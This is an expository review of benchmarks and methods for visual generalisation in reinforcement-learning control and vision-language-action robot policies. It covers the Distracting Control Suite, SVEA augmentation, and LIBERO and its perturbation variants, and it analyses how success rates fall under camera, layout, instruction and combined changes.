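The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated tasks in which an agent controls a body, for example to make a two-legged figure walk or to swing a ball into a cup. Agents can learn these tasks from camera images, but the camera, lighting and background never vary, so any change in the image matters for the task. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, point out that such a benchmark can't measure whether an agent filters out irrelevant changes.

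Their extension covers six of the tasks and adds three kinds of distraction: changed colours, a moved camera and real video footage behind the body. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of each. The physics and controls stay the same, so the movements that solve the task do not change. The background footage comes from up to 60 videos. In most tasks the floor becomes partly or fully transparent so the video shows through, but it stays solid for the walking figure because the floor matters there.

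In one experiment, Stone and colleagues faded the video in gradually. With weight β on the video, each background pixel is

β × video + (1 − β) × original background

The agents were trained without distractions and then tested with the video mixed into the background at different weights. The best agents lost half of their score before β reached 0.1, when the original background still made up more than 90% of the mixture. Colour changes had to reach 0.6 on their scale to cause the same loss, and camera changes 0.2. The three scales aren't strictly comparable, but losing half the score to such a faint video is striking on its own. It made no difference whether the video moved or stood still.

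Including videos in training helped. As the number of training videos grew, scores with those videos fell, while scores with 30 unseen ones rose and then levelled off. Sixty videos is few compared with the thousands of levels that Procgen agents needed, so the plateau may not hold for much larger collections. Varying the colours in training did little to improve scores.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents train in one fixed scene and are then tested zero-shot on four test sets. Two sets, one easy and one hard, randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body. The other two, also easy and hard, change only the background, replacing it with natural videos.

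A common baseline on this benchmark is DrQ, a reinforcement-learning method that slightly shifts each training image at random. On the easier video set, a DrQ agent scored 318 out of 1,000 at catching the ball in the cup and 485 at swinging up a pole on a cart. With no distractions, Stone and colleagues' version of DrQ scored 958 and 859 on these tasks. The scores for the walking task were much closer, at 682 with the videos and 711 without. The two sets of scores come from different laboratories whose set-ups differed somewhat, so the size of each fall is approximate. Even so, the contrast between tasks is a reason not to rely on only one task.

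### Altering images without spoiling the target

*Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020), which describes another benchmark built on the Control Suite, found that recent advances in learning image features were not enough for good results across a wide range of conditions. Data augmentation looked more promising. But in control, strong augmentation often made training unstable. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) traced the instability to how agents compute their learning targets in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*.

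The agents they studied learn a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total discounted reward to come if the agent takes action a after seeing images s. Nobody knows the true value, so training builds a target from the reward r that the agent received and its own prediction for the next moment:

q = r + γ × max Q_slow(s_next, a′)

The maximum is over possible next actions a′, and γ is the discount factor. Q_slow is a copy of the network that changes only gradually, which keeps the target steady. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards q.

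Earlier methods altered both the current images and the next ones. Suppose the agent moves the cup slightly to the left. If the next image is tinted green one time and purple another, Q_slow may give two different predictions, so the same movement leads to two different targets. Because the network learns from its own predictions, these errors can compound until training breaks down. An agent that sees only heavily altered images may also never learn the task properly, since control tasks are hard to learn even from clean ones.

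Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA, addresses both problems. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent draws a recorded moment from memory, made up of the current images, the action, the reward and the next images.
2. It computes the target q from the unaltered next images.
3. It makes an altered copy of the current images.
4. It predicts Q for both the unaltered and the altered copy, and adjusts the network to bring both predictions closer to the same target.

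With s_alt for the altered copy, the quantity to minimise is

L = α(Q(s, a) − q)² + β(Q(s_alt, a) − q)²

where α and β, usually 0.5 each, set the weight of the two copies. (This β has nothing to do with the video weight above.) The second term teaches the network that a green-tinted scene is worth as much as the original. The first keeps half of the training on clean images.

The part of the agent that chooses actions trains only on images without the augmentation, though every image undergoes DrQ's small random shift. It still benefits from the augmentation because it shares its image-processing layers with Q, and only the loss above adjusts those layers.

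Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ under six kinds of alteration on five tasks. SVEA needed less experience to learn than DrQ in 27 of the 30 combinations. They also trained a simulated robot arm in one fixed scene and tested it in 25 others with new camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. Both methods in the lower two rows used random convolution, which passes the image through a random filter to change colours and textures while mostly preserving shapes.

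| Method | Reach a mark, training scene | Reach a mark, new scenes | Push a cube, training scene | Push a cube, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100 | 60 | 76 | 26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59 | 77 | 13 | 12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100 | 89 | 72 | 48 |

The agent in the middle row trained only on altered images, without the clean ones. At reaching, it did worse in its training scene than in new scenes, which Hansen and colleagues suggest is because the plain training scene was unusual to it. It learned almost nothing on the harder pushing task. SVEA roughly matched plain DrQ in the training scene and did much better in new ones, although it still failed at more than half of the pushes there. The new scenes also changed the camera and lighting, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

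*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts SVEA among the methods that stabilise joint training of image features and policy. Other methods train the features separately, either before the policy or in alternation with it. The survey concludes that strong image alterations are necessary on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, however a method applies them.

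### Indifference only to what training imitates

Augmentation assumes that an alteration leaves the value of every action unchanged. Hansen and colleagues write this as

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), a)

for every image s, action a and alteration τ. Changing the scenery satisfies the condition, while hiding the ball would not. They then treat the new test scene as an alteration too, but an unknown one. Augmentation can be expected to help if the alterations used in training are varied enough to be likely to include those met in the test. Nothing in the argument covers other kinds of change.

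Their results show how much this matters. They trained SVEA separately with random convolution, which resembles the colour tests, and with random overlay, which blends an unrelated picture into the image and resembles the video tests. The table gives mean scores over five training runs on the harder colour set and the easier video set.

| Task | DrQ, new colours | SVEA convolution, new colours | DrQ, video | SVEA convolution, video | SVEA overlay, video |
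|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 520 | 760 | 682 | 612 | 819 |
| Stand | 770 | 942 | 873 | 795 | 961 |
| Swing up a pole | 586 | 837 | 485 | 606 | 782 |
| Catch a ball | 365 | 961 | 318 | 659 | 871 |
| Spin a finger-like hinge | 776 | 977 | 533 | 764 | 808 |
| **Average** | **603** | **895** | **578** | **687** | **848** |

Convolution brought large gains on new colours in every task, including 240 points at walking and 172 at standing. With video backgrounds, however, the same agents did worse than plain DrQ at those two tasks. The walking loss may be chance, because walking scores varied a great deal between training runs. Overlay was better than convolution on video in all five tasks and almost as good on new colours, where it averaged 889.

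DrQ's random shifts fit the same pattern. In Stone and colleagues' experiments, adding random crops to the underlying algorithm raised its undistracted score from 265 to over 800, because it made learning far more efficient. Yet a barely visible video still halved the score of the agents trained with crops. Small shifts prepare an agent for a scene that moves slightly within the frame, which is a different kind of change from adding footage of a street.

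The success of overlay has the same caveat as training on moved coins. An agent that has trained with unrelated pictures blended into its view has already seen the kind of change that video backgrounds introduce. A designer who expects video backgrounds can choose an augmentation to suit them, but nobody can list in advance the changes an agent will meet in a real kitchen.

### Pretrained vision in current robot policies

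Vision-language-action models (VLAs) get their visual variety from pretraining instead. Most of their image encoders, which turn camera pictures into features, are vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Pretraining seems to matter for these networks. When Hansen and colleagues trained a small vision transformer from scratch with DrQ, it scored 94 on a walking task with new colours, against 569 for a conventional network. SVEA raised the transformer's score to 877, about nine times its DrQ score but only about one and a half times the conventional network's.

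Pretrained encoders are probably part of the reason most visual changes had a relatively mild effect in Gao and colleagues' robot trials. But a policy may still make poor use of what its encoder detects. In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in three VLAs, using 1,500 recorded robot trajectories. They erased the features for the patches showing the robot arm and the object it was handling, at different depths of the network. Erasing them in early layers greatly increased the error in the predicted actions, but erasing them in the deepest layers made little difference. The image regions that contributed to the action were also more diffuse in the deepest layers.

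Luo and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers underuse the relevant parts of the image. Another possible explanation is that the early layers have already passed the necessary information to the parts of the network that compute the action. Erasing the patches in deeper layers would then do little harm, even in a policy that used them well.

Luo and colleagues' own model, DeepVision-VLA, feeds features from a second pretrained encoder, DINOv3, into its deeper layers. It also discards the half of DINOv3's image patches that seem least relevant to the action, many of which presumably show background. On four simulated tasks with 50 trials each, the success rate rose from 65.5% for their baseline to 88%. In a slightly different configuration, the success rate was 85% with DINOv3 and 77% with SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. Luo and colleagues attribute this difference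 to DINOv3's finer spatial detail. None of these comparisons involved a changed background, so they don't show which encoder copes better with one.

The paper reports a real-robot test of this under the heading "unseen background". The team added unfamiliar items such as flowers to the workspace, and the robot had to put first a banana and then a carrot on a plate. The paper doesn't state the number of trials for this test. The last column of the table assumes 20, because the main real-robot experiment used 20 per task and the scores here are consistent with that number.

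| Step | Model | Original scene | Unseen items added | Successes lost, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Baseline (QwenVLA-OFT) | 85% | 70% | 3 |
| Banana | DeepVision-VLA | 95% | 90% | 1 |
| Carrot | Baseline (QwenVLA-OFT) | 90% | 80% | 2 |
| Carrot | DeepVision-VLA | 95% | 90% | 1 |

Luo and colleagues report the losses on the banana step as relative changes, 18% for the baseline and 5% for DeepVision-VLA. Over both steps, DeepVision-VLA had two fewer successful trials and the baseline had five fewer. The only evidence that the new model is less sensitive to the background is this difference of three trials, which a few lucky grasps could have produced.

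The range of conditions is just as narrow. The paper doesn't state how many backgrounds the team used. It names pouring cola as a second task, but its results table covers only the fruit, and the banana and the carrot are two steps of one task. Flowers on the table are closer to clutter than to a new background, because a robot may have to reach around them. The policy may be robust, but this result can't support a general claim about unseen backgrounds.

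*Unified Diffusion VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly more systematic test. The model predicts a future camera image along with the actions that should lead to it. Chen and colleagues recorded demonstrations in front of three backgrounds and kept a fourth for testing. They used the fourth in only one task, putting blocks into a box, and the blocks in that test were also new. They report success rates above 80% and better results than two other VLAs, from 30 evaluations per method, and attribute this to the model's ability to generate images of unfamiliar targets. Since the objects and the background changed together, the scores can't show how much each affected performance. Separating the two effects would require testing the familiar blocks in front of the new background. Simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus allow that kind of comparison at a scale that few laboratories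 could manage with physical robots.

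## Robot benchmark scores that fall when the scene changes

VLA researchers report results on LIBERO more often than on any other simulated benchmark. In LIBERO, a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects on a table or in a kitchen. Jiang, Tan and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone (*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, 2026). Several models now succeed in more than 95% of episodes, but some of them fail most of the time when two objects are swapped or the camera is moved.

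### What a high LIBERO score requires

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA papers usually test 40 of them, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, every task is to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the right bowl by its position, such as next to the cookie box. In the Object suite, each task is to put a different grocery item in a basket. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same places and varies only what the robot has to do. Tasks in the Long suite take more steps.

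A policy normally trains on demonstrations of these tasks and then faces the same tasks in the test. In the notation T = (l, e, G), with e = (W, O, R₀), Zhou and colleagues describe how a test task relates to its training task as

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G

Only the starting layout R₀ differs between training and testing, and the difference is too small for a person to notice. A score of 95% therefore shows that a policy can repeat practised tasks in almost the same scenes.

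In the Object suite, the target object's starting position varies even less than the benchmark's task files allow. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, compared these files with the published starting positions. The files allow the target to start anywhere in a 5 by 5 cm square, but the published positions span at most 1.9 cm, and in six of the ten tasks the target always starts at the same point.

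Allada and colleagues then tested one of these tasks with a controller that received no image or instruction and always moved to the average published position for that task. It succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes, but in only 10 when they drew the target's position from the full square. The same controller succeeded in all 30 when given the true position, so the new positions were not harder to reach. They stress that this shows a shortcut is available, not that any trained policy takes it.

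Jiang and colleagues trained a policy that lacked most of the abilities LIBERO is supposed to test. Their network has 90 million parameters, against 7 billion for OpenVLA, and was not trained on other robot data. It has no language input and receives the task's number instead of an instruction. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with OpenVLA's and with the best published result for each suite.

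| Suite | Small network without language | OpenVLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| Object | 100.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 98.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| Long | 92.4 | 53.7 | 98.8 |

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate version for each suite and reported the best of several saved copies, which probably raised the scores a little. Even so, a policy with no understanding of language came within a point of the record on three suites. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in the original LIBERO experiments, where policies did no better with a meaningful encoding of the instruction than with an encoding of the task's number.

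None of this shows that the high-scoring VLAs are equally limited, because a capable policy would also score high. Telling a limited policy from a capable one requires a different test.

### One change at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten published models, four of them versions of OpenVLA, without further training under seven kinds of perturbation, one kind at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA, and π0 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The last column is the average fall over all ten models.

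| Perturbation | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1 | 94.2 | |
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the main camera | 59.7 | 15.8 | 62 |
| Robot start | Joint angles of the arm at the start | 37.2 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and similar distortions | 76.7 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1 | 70.4 | 30 |
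| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.8 | 79.6 | 30 |
| Wording | Instruction rewritten by a language model | 81.5 | 61.0 | 25 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 92.4 | 78.5 | 23 |

The best-known claim from this work is that performance drops "from 95% to below 30% under modest perturbations", and Fei and colleagues kept it in the version published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It is true of some models and perturbations. Six of the ten models fell below 30% when the camera changed, and three did when the robot started in a different pose.

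The claim does not hold for backgrounds. All six models that scored above 90% in the original scenes still scored at least 78% with new backgrounds. Only OpenVLA (25.3%) and WorldVLA (14.5%) fell below 30%, and both had scored below 80% in the original scenes. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' trials on a real robot, where most visual changes reduced performance only a little but a new camera viewpoint reduced it a lot.

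Calling the perturbations "modest" is also debatable. Some double the camera's distance to the scene, and others swing the camera around it by tens of degrees. A person would still recognise every object, but for a policy trained on only one viewpoint, positions in the image now correspond to different positions on the table.

### What the second camera contributes

Many of these models also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which the camera perturbation does not affect. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 16.8% under the camera perturbation, compared with 59.7% for the version with it. Under changed lighting, the scores were 68.2% without the wrist camera and 85.8% with it. The two versions' scores did not differ under new backgrounds.

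Fei and colleagues tested how much the policies depend on their cameras by replacing the images with black frames. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were not replaying memorised motions without looking. With only the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. A good score under changed lighting may therefore come in large part from the second camera's close-up view, which the lighting hardly affects. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the main camera, lost 72, 57 and 50 points when the lighting changed.

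### When the wording makes no difference

The rewritten instructions were often much harder to understand than the originals. In one, "plate" became "the flat surface used for holding food". OpenVLA-OFT's score still fell by only 16 points, so it seems to handle language well.

However, a policy that ignores the instruction would also be unaffected by new wording. A policy can do this in LIBERO because many scenes have only one task, so the image alone identifies it. Telling the explanations apart requires tests in which they predict different behaviour. The table shows what three idealised policies would do.

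| Test | Finds the named object in the image | Has memorised a place for each object's name | Has memorised a place for each scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | No change | No change if it recognises the name | No change |
| Instruction left blank | Doesn't know what to fetch | Doesn't know where to go | No change |
| Another object named | Goes to that object | Goes to where that object stood in training | Goes to the original target's place |
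| Named object moved | Goes to its new position | Goes to its old position | Goes to its old position |

In the second test, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. It did about as well as before on the Object suite and much worse only on the Long suite. In the third, they named a different object from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success criterion to match. Success fell almost to zero. In the episodes they examined, the robot usually fetched the original object. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup. They conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

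Whether that conclusion holds depends on the suite. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested π0 and its successor π0.5 with every instruction replaced by a generic command such as "do something". The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Suite | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.2 | 47.8 |
| Object | 43.4 | 56.2 |
| Goal | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| Long | 30.2 | 72.8 |

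In the Goal suite, the scene doesn't indicate which of the ten tasks the robot should do, so without the instruction even a skilled policy would pick the right one only about 10% of the time. Both models succeeded at about that rate or lower, so they must normally use the instruction there. In the other suites they lost much but not all of their success, so they were using both the instruction and the scene.

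The rewording results fit this explanation. In the final version of LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% with reworded instructions on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite. The average over all four suites hides how badly rewording hurts performance where the policy needs the words.

Different training data can make a policy depend more on its instructions. *MESA* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the objects and their positions vary widely between episodes. When π0.5 received a random instruction from the benchmark instead of the correct one, its success rate dropped sharply, and it succeeded only when it happened to attempt the intended task.

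The swap test only works in scenes where the robot could do more than one task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found nine valid swaps per scene in the Goal suite and five in the Object suite, but none in the Spatial suite, because all ten of its tasks share one goal.

### Reaching for where the object used to be

Fei and colleagues also split their layout perturbation into two parts. Adding unfamiliar objects barely lowered the scores of five of the models, including π0, but moving the target lowered scores much more. The models could evidently ignore clutter, but they had learned where to reach partly from the target's usual position.

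Zhou and colleagues found more extreme cases with LIBERO-PRO, their extension of the benchmark. A policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket picked up alphabet soup when they put it in the dressing's place. When they removed the dressing and left its spot empty, the arm still went there and closed its gripper on air. When they kept the original scene but replaced the instruction with random letters, the policy made nearly the same movements as before.

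Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 units, and that of π0.5 did so at about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as sensitive to even small offsets. If the units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, the limits are 20 and 40 cm. Allada and colleagues measured the published starting positions in LIBERO and found that those for each target fit inside a circle with a radius of 4.5 cm. Their blind controller failed in every trial when its goal was 4 cm off. A policy that still succeeds when the target has moved 10 or 15 cm must therefore be correcting its movements by sight, though not enough to find an object on the other side of the table.

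In another test, the policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both in sequence. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that it had memorised fragments of motion without learning how the steps fit together. They report these cases as qualitative observations, without success rates, so the cases don't establish how often such failures happen.

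The main experiments measured success rates over 50 episodes per task for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The paper's headline result, a drop from above 90% to 0.0%, describes only the worst combinations of model and change. When objects were moved in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, but π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes. This difference was not visible in their standard LIBERO scores, and it matters to anyone choosing between the models.

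### A memorised place or an ignored instruction

A robot that reaches for an object's old position may be ignoring the instruction, or it may be using the object's name to recall a place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by testing six VLAs on five tasks from the Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the robot was heading even if it then dropped the object.

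First, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. π0.5 usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This result fits both explanations, as the last row of the table of idealised policies shows.

Next, they kept the scene the same but requested a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location of the scene's original task, so the new instruction had hardly any effect on them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 responded to the new instruction, but they went to where the requested object had stood in training instead of finding it in the image.

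π0.5 was partly able to find the object as well. The network's attention from the object's name to the image followed the object to its new position, which did not happen in π0 or π0-FAST. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route by which the instruction affects the action directly, without passing through the image, π0.5 reached the moved object in 64 of 200 episodes, up from 29 by the same strict count. In the original scenes, the blocked version still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. The standard LIBERO test therefore can't detect whether a policy depends on the remembered location, because the remembered and actual locations coincide.

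### How far the benchmark and the training data are to blame

Liu, Zhu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the data from earlier ones. They measured how quickly the robot learned each new task and how much it forgot of the old ones, which required testing it again on the tasks it had trained on. LIBERO was not meant to measure how well a policy copes with new scenes, but researchers later began to train on all the tasks of a suite at once and to treat the resulting score as evidence of general ability.

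Jiang and colleagues point out that a fall on LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-PRO may reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the official test, because both benchmarks go outside the range of the training data. To check for overfitting to the published starting layouts, they drew new ones from LIBERO's own generator and ran 10,000 episodes per policy. Success rates for three policies, including π0.5, changed by less than one point.

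The same kind of check did expose overfitting on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts chains of five tasks. The blocks' starting positions vary in training but are always the same in the official test. When Jiang and colleagues also varied them in the test, within the training range, the X-VLA model's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks per chain to 3.14.

Fine-tuning on narrow data may explain much of the weakness that remains. Models such as π0 are first trained on large and varied robot datasets, but the versions in these tests were then fine-tuned on LIBERO. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO has an average of 2.6 tasks per scene and that its demonstrations of the same task follow very similar paths. If narrow fine-tuning is the cause, the tests reveal the limits of the fine-tuning, and the same model might do better after more varied training.

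Wang and colleagues (Robotics: Science and Systems) collected such data. Their set has 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks, six in each of 100 scenes. They fine-tuned five models on it and tested them at five levels, each adding another change to those of the level before. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly moved objects | 65.2 | 39.4 |
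| 2 | Larger movements | 53.2 | 29.6 |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 36.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | New colours, textures and sizes, unseen objects and look-alikes | 24.1 | 11.5 |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0 | 8.2 |

More varied data did not stop scores from falling. π0.5 was the best model at every level, yet its success rate at Level 5 was only 28% of its Level 1 rate. At Level 4, it succeeded in 28.9% of trials with look-alike objects nearby but in only 7.2% of trials with unseen objects.

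The paper gives the average decline from Level 1 to Level 5 as 31.2%, but this is a difference in percentage points, and the relative decline is 79%. It also calls the last drop, of about 3.3 points, modest, although that is more than a quarter of the remaining success rate. Because each level starts from a lower score than the one before, the drops in points can't show which change reduces performance most.

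To support their argument about training data, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the much larger LIBERO-Plus training set. The model then scored 0.9% at Level 1, compared with 29.0% after training on their own data. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of movements in their demonstrations. That may be part of the reason, but their Level 1 scenes also closely resemble their training scenes, which favours the model trained on their data. The time limit may also have lowered Level 1 scores, since each episode ended after 1.1 times the average human completion time and success rates rose when the team allowed more time.

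*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, groups the tests in its benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, by how they relate to the training data: in-distribution conditions, new combinations and new domains. These groups are similar to the distinctions that Kirk and colleagues drew for games. π0.5, again the best model, scored 64.0% on the spatial test of new combinations but only 21.2% on the corresponding task test, a difference of about 43 points that a single average would have hidden.

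### Scores of newer models

Newer models score considerably higher on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5, which was not among the ten models in the original study, scored 84.6% overall across the seven kinds of perturbation in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5 in that paper's comparison.

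The biggest improvement is in episodes where the robot's starting pose changes. ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of them, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and 6.6% for π0. Changed camera viewpoints remained difficult for ΔWAM, which scored 60.9% while the best competing model scored about 76%. A method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made a policy less sensitive to visual changes, but the policy scored only 50.8% overall because it still did badly with reworded instructions and new starting poses.

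The way the benchmark was built may explain some of the newer models' lead over the original ten. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or nearly all of their baseline models solved, which left 10,030 after some balancing between categories. The filter removed tasks that the older models had solved, while π0.5 and later models played no part in the selection. The effect is probably small, since OpenVLA-OFT's score under camera changes, for example, was 59.7% before the filtering and 56.4% after it.

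A high total score on LIBERO-Plus also does not rule out reliance on memorised positions. Its layout category mixes moved targets with added clutter, which many models handle well, and it preserves the target's relation to nearby objects. LIBERO-PRO's position test instead swaps the target with another object. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded in only 16.6% of episodes under that test. Their method raised this to 40.8% without retraining, by strengthening the influence of the object's position in the image and weakening that of the remembered position.

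## Several changes at once, and training on them

LIBERO-Plus's main tests change one thing at a time. A robot moved to another room faces new walls, new light and a slightly different camera position at once, so the single-change scores are useful only if they predict what several changes do together. Researchers have also begun to train policies on the kinds of change they test, which can raise scores greatly but makes them harder to interpret.

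### What two changes should cost

The simplest prediction is that each change reduces a policy's success rate by a fixed proportion, whatever else has changed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of unperturbed episodes, 59.7% with a moved camera and 77.1% with a changed layout. It therefore kept 61.5% of its original success rate when the camera moved and 79.4% when the layout changed. With both changes, the predicted success rate would be 97.1% × 0.615 × 0.794, or about 47%.

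Fei and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on OpenVLA-OFT with six kinds of change, which form 15 pairs. They left out rewording the instructions because the model partly ignores them. They ran 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair.

Their measure is a covariance. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. If every condition has the same number of trials, s₁₁/S is the fraction of all successful episodes that had both changes. The covariance compares this with the fractions that had each change:

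Δ = s₁₁/S − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S²

Over a common denominator, most terms cancel:

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S²

Since S² is positive, Δ is negative exactly when s₁₁s₀₀ < s₁₀s₀₁. Dividing both sides by s₀₀² gives

s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀)

The left side is the share retained under both changes, and the right side is the product of the shares retained under each change alone. A negative covariance therefore means that the two changes together do more damage than the product predicts.

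With the camera and layout both changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 35.95% of trials. In this experiment, where the single changes were slightly harder than in the main one, the model scored 57.30% with the moved camera and 71.75% with the changed layout. The predicted score for both changes together is therefore about 42%, which is a fairer comparison than the 47% predicted from the main experiment and makes the shortfall 6 points instead of 11. The covariance for this pair is only about −0.009, so its size gives little idea of the practical loss.

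The next table shows six of the 15 pairs. The predictions assume that the unperturbed rate was again 97.1%, since the results for this experiment don't include one.

| Pair of changes | Predicted success, % | Measured success, % | Shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 50.6 | 37.70 | 12.9 |
| Background and image noise | 63.1 | 51.05 | 12.1 |
| Lighting and camera | 48.4 | 39.65 | 8.8 |
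| Layout and camera | 42.3 | 35.95 | 6.4 |
| Camera and robot start | 23.1 | 19.05 | 4.0 |
| Lighting and robot start | 33.1 | 29.65 | 3.4 |

All 15 pairs fell short, and would have even if the unperturbed rate had been 100%. Three of the shortfalls, all involving lighting, were not statistically significant. Only five would remain significant after correcting for 15 tests, but shortfalls in all 15 pairs are hard to attribute to chance.

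New backgrounds look more harmful here than in the tests of single changes. A new background alone cut the model's success rate by a relative 12%, but adding one after the camera had moved cut the remaining success rate by 34%.

Fei and colleagues conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable" and that the model's internal features are entangled. A simpler explanation, that the robot can tolerate only a limited error, would also fit. Suppose the gripper can be 3 cm off and still grasp a cup. If a moved camera adds an error of 2 cm and a new background adds another 2 cm in the same direction, the robot copes with either change but not with both, even if its internal features are not entangled.

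The published version of the paper adds a test in which a real robot picks up cookies. The results cover only one change at a time, although Fei and colleagues present the test as a check on combined changes. Success fell from 66.7% to between 26.7% and 46.7%, depending on the change. The results for combined changes therefore come from one model in one simulator.

### Which starting states fail

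Multiplying success rates also assumes that different changes cause failures in unrelated episodes. Suppose a policy always fails from the same 5% of starting states and none of the six changes affects it. Multiplying its six single-change scores predicts 0.95⁶, or 74%, for all six changes together, but the policy would still score 95%. Dividing by the unperturbed rate, as in the calculation above, corrects this case but not the general problem.

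Sawada and Kasahara (2026) compare outcomes state by state in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*. They fixed 400 configurations, ten for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks. Each configuration combines a starting state with settings for the camera, lighting, robot start, image quality, wording and how accurately the arm carries out commands. Six policies each attempted every configuration with each change alone and then with all six changes together, at three levels of severity.

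This gives three rates to compare. S_indep is the product of the six single-change success rates, S_conj is the fraction of configurations that succeed under every change separately, and S_sim is the success rate with all six changes at once. The difference between prediction and result then splits in two:

S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj)

The first bracket depends on whether the single changes cause failures in the same configurations. The second measures the net effect of applying the changes together. In an invented example from the paper, three of the six changes each cause one failure among six starting states, each time in a different state. The product of the single-change success rates predicts 58% success. The policy succeeds from three of the six states (50%) under each change alone, but from only two (33%) under the combination. The covariance in LIBERO-Plus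 can't separate these effects because it uses only the overall success rates.

Even the second bracket can hide many changes in outcome, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. Sawada and Kasahara call a configuration an emergent failure if it succeeds under each change alone but fails under the combination, and a compensated success if it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under the combination. In the most affected condition, 34.5% of configurations were one or the other. In another condition, 29.0% were, although the net difference was too small to detect. For the policy VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity, 75% of failures under the combination were emergent, so testing each change alone would not have revealed them.

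Compensated successes are puzzling, since extra difficulties should not help. Chance could produce many of them when a policy picks its actions partly at random. If every run had a 90% chance of success, whatever the changes, 47% of configurations would fail at least one of the six single tests, and 90% of those would succeed in the combined one. Sawada and Kasahara reran the partly random policies and found rates within a few percentage points of the first ones. That alone doesn't rule out chance, because purely random outcomes would also give similar rates each time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for policies that always choose the same action from the same input.

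### Twelve models on VLA-GAUGE

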